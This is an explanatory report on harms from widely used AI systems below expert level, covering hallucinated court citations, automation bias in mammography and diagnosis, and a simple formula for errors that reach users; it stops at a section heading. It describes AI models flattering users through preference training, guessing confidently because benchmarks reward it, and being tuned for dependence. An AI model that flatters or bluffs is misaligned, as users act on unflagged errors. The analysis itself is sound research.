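# Harms from Widely Used AI Systems That Stay Below Expert Level

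## The question, and a way to compare the harms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer health questions, draft court filings, flag suspicious spots on X-rays, write software and steer cars along motorways. They can cause harm without surpassing human ability, although discussion of their dangers often focuses on machines far more capable than any person. A chatbot can state a falsehood or flatter someone into a bad decision, and a doctor or a student can rely on a tool until a skill fades or never forms. Such harms come from systems that are useful, popular and sometimes wrong, and they would continue even if AI stopped improving.

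In the plateau scenario, widely deployed AI systems stop improving before they match human experts. The question is which harms from misalignment would then matter most. Misalignment means that a system's learned behaviour serves something other than the user's or the public's interest, such as approval, engagement or a test score.

One candidate is confident error, a false output given with no sign of doubt. It is usually called hallucination when the system has made the content up. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy on the task justifies. It can lead to deskilling, where a person loses an ability, or to an unformed skill, where a person never acquires the ability because a machine did the work during their training. Sycophancy means putting agreement, flattery or validation ahead of accuracy or the user's interests. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a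 person's judgment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, includes a version of the plateau supposition. This version, "Progress stalls", is one of four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which rated all four as plausible. In it, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still hallucinate and need people to write detailed prompts, supply context and review the output. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots.

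The scenario, in which gains run out after 2025, has proved a poor forecast for the best systems. In 2026, AI helped to produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and of the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions both results and then turns to simple questions that the same generation of models gets wrong. The scenario is still worth examining, partly because of this contrast and partly because many people never use the best systems.

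### Three senses of "below expert level"

The phrase can refer to a system's average ability, to its worst-case ability, or to what a person achieves with the system in hand.

Frontier models (the most capable of their day) exceed experts in many fields on average ability, but not everyone gets one. OpenAI says its chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026). Free users do not get its best model. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that free plans did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship in July. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that free users would get another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by default, with unlimited text chats. The split continued in the next generation. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) listed GPT-6 Sol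 for subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for the free and low-cost plans. Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 followed in November for the higher-priced plans and that OpenAI gave no date for everyone else.

Tools inside other products can lag further behind. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing infrastructure to install new systems. A new model also may not be better at everything. Schock reports, from OpenAI's own test results, that GPT-6.2 hallucinated much less than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had earlier complained of factual errors, but that the two had similar error rates on difficult medical, legal and financial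 questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests models' worst-case ability. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times, without search or other tools. The usual score is the share of single tries that are correct. Their stricter score is the chance that four tries at each of the four versions, sixteen answers in all, are all correct. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *n*.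 One wrong answer in six therefore lowers the result for that question from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of its four results.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly and averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. The gap between the two scores is wider for lower-ranked models.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen answers correct |
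|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These results are from high settings for reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's result fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

GPT-6 Luna shares its name with the model on ChatGPT's free plan, but OpenAI tunes the ChatGPT version for conversation, so Luna's score is only a rough guide to what free users see. The 75% figure also isn't an estimate of everyday accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in earlier trials. Human raters got 90.8% of the seed questions right, and if their mistakes fell at random, a person with that record would get sixteen in a row right only about one time in five. Kelly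 and colleagues did not give people the sixteen-answer test, so their result doesn't prove that models are less consistent than people. It does show that a score from single tries can hide a good deal of unreliability, and that the cheaper models have far more of it.

Ability in the user's hands is harder to measure than either of these. A user may leave out an important fact, misread a sound answer or fail to notice a bad one, and any of these can bring the result below expert level even when the model alone is above it. Bengio and colleagues say that the relation between benchmark scores and real-world performance is poorly understood; a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. According to Schock, OpenAI concedes that its tests do not show how often errors occur in everyday use of ChatGPT. Ability in the user's hands is still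 the sense that matters for judging harm, because a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it.

### Misalignment or incompetence

A behaviour is a sign of misalignment if training or design rewarded it even though it works against the user. A wrong answer alone does not meet this test.

Some failures are plainly incompetence. The wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* included 132 mistakes in simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model reached the correct result in its written steps but gave a different one in its final line. It is hard to think of a training signal that would favour this, and no developer benefits from it.

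Preference training adjusts a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. If raters tend to score encouragement above criticism, training rewards encouragement. A chatbot might then praise a user's weak business plan, and the user may put savings into a business that an honest reader would have warned against. The same chatbot might list the plan's flaws well for someone who asked for them, so the praise doesn't come from a lack of ability and meets the test for misalignment.

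Confident guessing is a mixed case. When a chatbot invents a date for an obscure event, its lack of knowledge is incompetence, but its certainty may come from how it was rewarded in training. If a scoring rule gives a mark for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *Humanity's First Exam* scores answers this way, as many school exams do, and a developer who trained a model to raise such a score would be training it to guess.

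Some evidence suggests that how confident a wrong answer sounds varies separately from how often a model is wrong. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to label a sample of failed answers for whether they expressed doubt or offered an alternative. It labelled 39% of those from Anthropic's models this way, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second model gave lower figures in the same order. The researchers did not check how often the models hedge when they are right, so the hedging may be no use as a warning. But gaps this wide between companies suggest that training choices affect how sure a mistaken answer sounds.

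The test is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know exactly what a developer rewarded and have to infer it from the system's behaviour. Over-reliance and deskilling only partly fit the test, because they are changes in people, and ordinary convenience can cause them even when nothing is wrong with the system's aims. They become misalignment harms when a company designs a system to make users dependent on it, or when a system learns to respond in ways that discourage users from checking its output.

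This distinction matters if AI ability plateaus. Better models would normally fix incompetence, but a plateau rules them out. Rewarded behaviour can still get worse, because a company can keep tuning a product for users' approval or the time they spend on it long after its abilities stop improving.

### What automation leaves to people

Whether a machine's error does harm depends a good deal on the person who receives it. Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information or their own checks. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as a spell-checker's false correction. It also leads to omission errors, in which a person misses something the machine did not flag, such as a misspelt word that was not underlined.

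*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, found both kinds of error wherever decision aids were imperfect, in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent the bias. Complacency, a related failing, is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. It appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both bias and complacency. If they are right, a line under the chat box advising users to check important facts will do little to prevent either.

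*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why checking fails. It deals with chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automatic process, and skill decays without use. After years of watching the process, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced, but will have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than average. Knowledge of how a plant behaves grows only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual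 operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper difficulty is that the operator has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the plant has a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

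Not all of this applies to a lawyer reading a draft or a patient reading an answer. A plant's state keeps changing while the operator thinks, but a reader can stop and look things up. The points about practice and attention do apply, and chatbots are worse than plant controllers in one respect. Bainbridge says automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a language model's false sentences are as fluent as its true ones.

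If AI systems stopped improving before reaching expert level, they would also need human checkers permanently, and those checkers would get less practice each year. While systems are improving quickly, a human checker can look like a temporary measure until the systems no longer need one.

### Counting the errors that get through

A little arithmetic puts these pieces together. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *a* the chance that the user ends up wrong when the advice is wrong, and *r* the chance that the user ends up wrong when the advice is right. Let *h* be the user's error rate without any help. Assistance lowers the number of errors only if

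*e·a* + (1 − *e*)·*r* < *h*

The first term counts errors that pass from the machine to the user. The second counts cases in which the user had good advice but went wrong by rejecting or misunderstanding it. For someone who copies every answer, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0, so the condition becomes *e* < *h*, which means the machine must be better than the person. Someone who checks answers well can gain even from a machine that is worse than they are.

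Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and its users end up wrong on 30% of those errors. Then 3 errors get through in every 100 answers. Now suppose the developer halves the error rate to 5%, but users check less because they see fewer mistakes, and the share of errors that get through (*a*) doubles to 60%. The rate is still 3 in every 100 answers. If the improvement also persuades people to ask three million questions a day instead of one million, the number of accepted errors rises from 30,000 to 90,000 a day.

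The doubling is an assumption, though some evidence supports its direction. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Experiments in mammography and diagnosis have measured *a* and *r*.

The number of accepted errors can rise without raising the total number of errors. If *r* is 1%, users of the improved system go wrong in just under 4% of cases (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395). That is a large improvement for people who would be wrong 10% of the time on their own, and each additional user of this kind lowers the total. A specialist with an unaided error rate of 3% would do worse with the same tool and the same habits, and would benefit only if *a* were below 41%. So the same below-expert system can help the public and harm professionals.

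Misalignment can raise *a* as well as *e*. A flattering or overconfident manner doesn't change the machine's error rate, but it makes each error more likely to go uncaught.

It also matters which questions the machine gets wrong. Split *h* into the user's unaided error rate on the cases where the machine is wrong, *h*<sub>w</sub>, and on the cases where it is right, *h*<sub>r</sub>. The condition then becomes

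*e*·(*a* − *h*<sub>w</sub>) < (1 − *e*)·(*h*<sub>r</sub> − *r*)

with the damage from bad advice on the left and the benefit of good advice on the right. Damage is greatest where *h*<sub>w</sub> is small, that is, where the machine fails on things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* found this pattern. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy ran in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, while models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people do well. Someone who looks at the picture will usually catch such an error. Someone who defers takes on a mistake they would probably never have made.

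The formula leaves out severity, so a wrong film recommendation and a wrong drug dose each count as one error. It also treats *h* as fixed, but if long use of a tool erodes its users' skill, *h* rises and the tool passes the test more easily. A fair comparison needs the error rate those users would have had without the tool, which may be impossible to measure once everyone has used it for years.

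The formula also doesn't account for the fact that millions of people may receive the same error. Doctors who work separately make different mistakes, and a second opinion catches some of them. A widely used model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and asking a rival model may not help. Kelly and colleagues looked at families of questions in which three or more models failed at least one version. On average, 61% of the failed tries in a family fell on a single version, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a random version. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models, from three competing companies, failed the same version and had little trouble with the other three.

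## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier court decisions, which the judge can look up. Language models can write convincing citations to decisions that don't exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, and they used ChatGPT to help oppose a motion to dismiss. Their filing cited at least six invented decisions and included quotations from them. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a plausible name for a claim against an airline.

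When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and filed what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. This account comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material.

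### From one case to 2,334

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

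Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. A case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions that discuss an unconfirmed allegation of AI use.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the split at about 60% self-represented litigants and 40% lawyers. By November, the database had more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries on 28 October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026),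 he provisionally classes 64% as self-represented and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

Booth (2025) reported in *Lawyers warned over use of AI after fake case law cited* that 18 of the claimant's 45 citations in an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank were fictitious. In June 2025, the English High Court held in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research.

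A year later, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, admitted citing invented cases before the same court in its papers for *Tobosaru*, an extradition appeal described in Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026). The CPS accepted that AI may have been the source but blamed the failure to check, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. Managers reviewed 78 other cases by the lawyer responsible, found no similar problems and rated the work as good. The lawyer's good record fits the evidence that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. In November 2026 a senior prosecutor's citation of another non-existent case made the news. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’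 in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

### Why a model invents a case

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the problem in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a huge body of text. A large model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns. But no pattern links one person's birthday to another's, so a model that did not learn the date in training can only guess.

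To prove that such guesses lead to errors, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge of true and false statements. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods of the same kind. The model counts as calling a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. The share of false statements that the model generates then satisfies

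error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. So if a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also produce false ones.

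The size of the problem depends on what share of facts appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), did not consider that a model might answer "I don't know".

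Legal citations combine a strict format with arbitrary details. A model can learn the format, which puts party names, a volume, a page and a year in a fixed order, much as it learns spelling. But the page a little-known decision starts on is arbitrary, so the model can't work it out from the format. A model that has learned the format but not the details can therefore write a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

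A finished product doesn't have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave answers only from a fixed list, and otherwise said "I don't know," would never hallucinate. The second stage of their explanation is about why chatbots don't say "I don't know" more often.

### What a guess is worth

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare it with its rivals on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks favour guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even a random guess at a birthday is worth an average of 1/365 of a point, while an abstention scores 0.

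If each wrong answer loses *k* points, the expected score of a guess becomes *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence level *t* should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for 50% confidence, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% level, but their formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score of answering. Where it is negative, "I don't know" is the better choice.

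| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

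Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence level and a penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. They argue that new hallucination tests will not be enough while models that guess still score higher on all the other benchmarks.

This account is weakest in explaining how tests affect a model's behaviour. Benchmark scores influence what developers aim for, but they do not train the model, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The link is more direct when developers train models on benchmark questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where training rewards a number that matches the correct answer and never rewards declining to answer. Some evidence also suggests that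 changing the reward changes the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Reform of the benchmarks has been slow. The argument reached *Nature* in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In August, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a four-point penalty to products that look up documents before they answer, but did not tell the products about the penalty, although Kalai and colleagues recommend doing so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate for each model. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that got at least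 45% of the questions right, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026).

These are additional tests, the approach that Kalai and colleagues thought insufficient. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found in September that four prominent benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. All four date from 2019 to 2021, so they are a weak guide to how developers grade models today. But *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of easy questions that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, also gives no credit for it.

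### Are invented citations in decline?

Charlotin's figures for 2026 fall from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But the database held only 712 cases on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so about 230 of the 944, or a quarter, must have been added later. Late entries have continued. Vaquill AI, a legal technology company, recorded a total of 2,184 on 10 October 2026, so Charlotin added 150 cases in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases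 date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those 150 were older.

Another 86 late entries would bring the third quarter level with the first. The fourth quarter looks much lower, at 2.2 cases a day against 4.1 in the third, but about 100 late entries would close that gap too. The decline may be real, but it is too early to tell from these figures. They do suggest that the rapid growth of 2025 is over.

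More people are probably using AI tools in court, so even a flat count of invented citations would suggest that the tools have improved. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal civil cases, found that the share filed by people without lawyers rose from a long-term level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* that its researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022.

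The British figures are less encouraging. Lee's tracker had 76 entries on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and gained 24 in the next eight weeks. These dates show when Lee added the entries, so the new ones may also include old decisions. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and admits that this was wrong.

### What the database cannot count

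No one knows how many court filings contain AI-written text, so the database cannot give an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, makes a rough estimate by comparing about 955 documented US cases with the 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one in roughly 41,000. Most of those 40 million probably involved no AI. If AI had helped with a tenth of them, the rate would be about one in 4,200. If courts also noticed only one hallucination in ten, it would be about one in 420. Both fractions are guesses, and together they raise the estimated rate a hundredfold.

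A case enters the database only if someone notices the error and a court writes about it. In *Tobosaru*, junior counsel raised questions shortly before the appellants did (Legal Futures). An uncontested claim, or one that settles early, may never get that scrutiny. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than the database held (MPR News, 2025). Judges who have grown tired of the subject might also strike out a fake citation without comment, which would lower the count for reasons unrelated to the models. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

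It is also often unclear whether AI was involved. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that no particular model was identified in most incidents up to December 2025. In one of the oldest entries, an Australian court said only that a man representing himself "may have had some assistance", perhaps from a program such as ChatGPT. Lee's tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee stresses that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Detection software cannot settle this yet. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. General trackers of AI incidents share many of these weaknesses.

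The database is also a poor measure of harm, because the errors most likely to change a result are the ones nobody notices. An invented case that the court catches cannot decide the outcome, so the damage is mostly wasted time, legal costs and lost reputation. That can still be expensive. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). But Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers win despite hallucinations in their filings because they were right on the merits.

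### Errors that are harder to look up

A filing can also mislead a court by citing a real case for a point the case does not make, or by relying on a ruling that a higher court has overturned. These errors are not new. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven instances of misrepresented case law and ten of fabricated case law. Hicks, writing for the non-profit Free Law Project, describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which models wrote briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily.

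Such errors may be taking the place of invented cases, but no one has counted them over time. *Solving hallucinations with LOIS*, from the software company Filevine, reports an audit of 2,073 citations in federal filings from cases where judges had already identified problems. Filevine's checking tool flagged 38.2% of the citations for a lawyer to review and rated 8.4% as severe, which generally meant a misdescribed ruling or a wrong or non-existent case. These rates may not hold for other filings, and Filevine sells the tool. Lawyers were also overstating precedents long before chatbots existed, and the audit had no comparison group of briefs written without AI.

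If AI capabilities plateau, invented citations should be the easier problem to solve, because the remedies do not depend on more capable models. Free Law Project's lookup service checks citations against more than 18 million real ones and flags any it cannot find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider having courts run such checks automatically. Developers can also train a model to abstain without teaching it more law. OpenAI argues that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model, since one that can't understand Māori can say so when asked a question in that language. A developer may still hesitate to sell a product that declines half of the hard questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, if a rival's product answers them all.

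Misreadings of real cases would persist longer than invented citations. A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader can tell which answers are wrong, and it can take an expert to judge whether a decision supports an argument. A lookup service will confirm that the case exists, which may even reassure a user who has misunderstood it. Someone without legal training, the typical user in Charlotin's database, is unlikely to spot the mistake.

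The other side's lawyer, if there is one, has good reason to expose a misread or overturned case but no reason to point out a needless concession, which helps their client. Hicks's only safeguard against needless concessions is a lawyer who knows the client and the case, which people who represent themselves don't have.

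## Wrong AI suggestions in mammography and diagnosis

Court records contain only the errors that someone noticed, but medical researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many doctors accept them. This directly measures *a*, the chance that a user ends up wrong when the advice is wrong. Mammograms (breast X-rays) suit these experiments because a tissue sample or a few years of follow-up can show whether a woman had cancer.

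### A simulated adviser that was wrong 12 times in 40

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

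| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors per 100 images if the AI is wrong 30% of the time | Errors per 100 images if it is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 | 23 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 | 22 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 | 20 |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years' experience, but there were only five of them, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for more tests.

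The last two columns come from the error formula in the first section, *e·a* + (1 − *e*)·*r*. Inexperienced readers have an error rate of 0.802 when the AI is wrong (*a*) and 0.203 when it is right (*r*). If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, as in the experiment, they would misread 0.30 × 0.802 + 0.70 × 0.203, or 38%, of the images. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they would misread 23%.

This assumes that readers would treat a wrong suggestion the same way whether such suggestions were common or rare. They might well check less if the system seldom failed. But even if inexperienced readers accepted every wrong suggestion from the 5% system, their error rate would only rise from 23% to 24%. Of the 23 errors per 100 images, 4 come from wrong suggestions. In the other 19, the suggestion was right and the reader chose a different grade. The readers in the experiment would have made fewer errors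 by copying a system this accurate every time.

The table can't show whether either system would be worth having, because Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones and did not measure how well the radiologists read without suggestions. The system that is wrong 5% of the time would help inexperienced readers only if they misread more than 23% of images on their own.

### Cancers the software did not mark

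A wrong grade can lead to a commission error. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested for omission errors, using Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without help, then read them again with Lunit six weeks later. The researchers chose a test set in which Lunit missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

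On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

The false alarms did less damage. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. One possible reason is that checking a marked spot is easier than searching the whole image for an unmarked cancer.

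Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations a second when the software had missed a cancer, down from 0.47. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that gaze changed only when the software was wrong. A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers caught so many fewer cancers, so some readers may have seen the abnormality and dismissed it. The order of the readings may also have contributed. If readers were less willing to recall women in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as they did. Everyone used the software in the second round, so the experiment can't separate the software's effect from that of a repeat reading.

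Software can also draw radiologists' attention to the right place. Hall (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different commercial product. They looked at the abnormal areas for longer when they used the product. A measure of overall accuracy rose by 4%, although sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change.

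### Errors in chatbot advice and tissue analysis

Doctors also follow bad advice when they can choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

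About 70% of the participants looked at the AI recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of those cases. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

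Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI model that made its own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated again with the model's figure in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one method of DNA analysis requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right followed the model to the wrong side of 25%. In another 29, seeing the model's figure led an expert to correct a mistake.

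By this measure, the switches did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Whether the model helped therefore depends on whether treatment is based on the exact percentage or on the 25% line.

The 7% cannot be compared with the more severe mammography results, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those where the model was right, while Dratsch and colleagues looked only at wrong suggestions. Some of the 38 switches might have happened even without the model, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. Time pressure from a ten-second countdown did not make the switches more common (there were 19 with it and 19 without), but it raised their average error from 19 points to 28.

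### What AI adds to a screening programme

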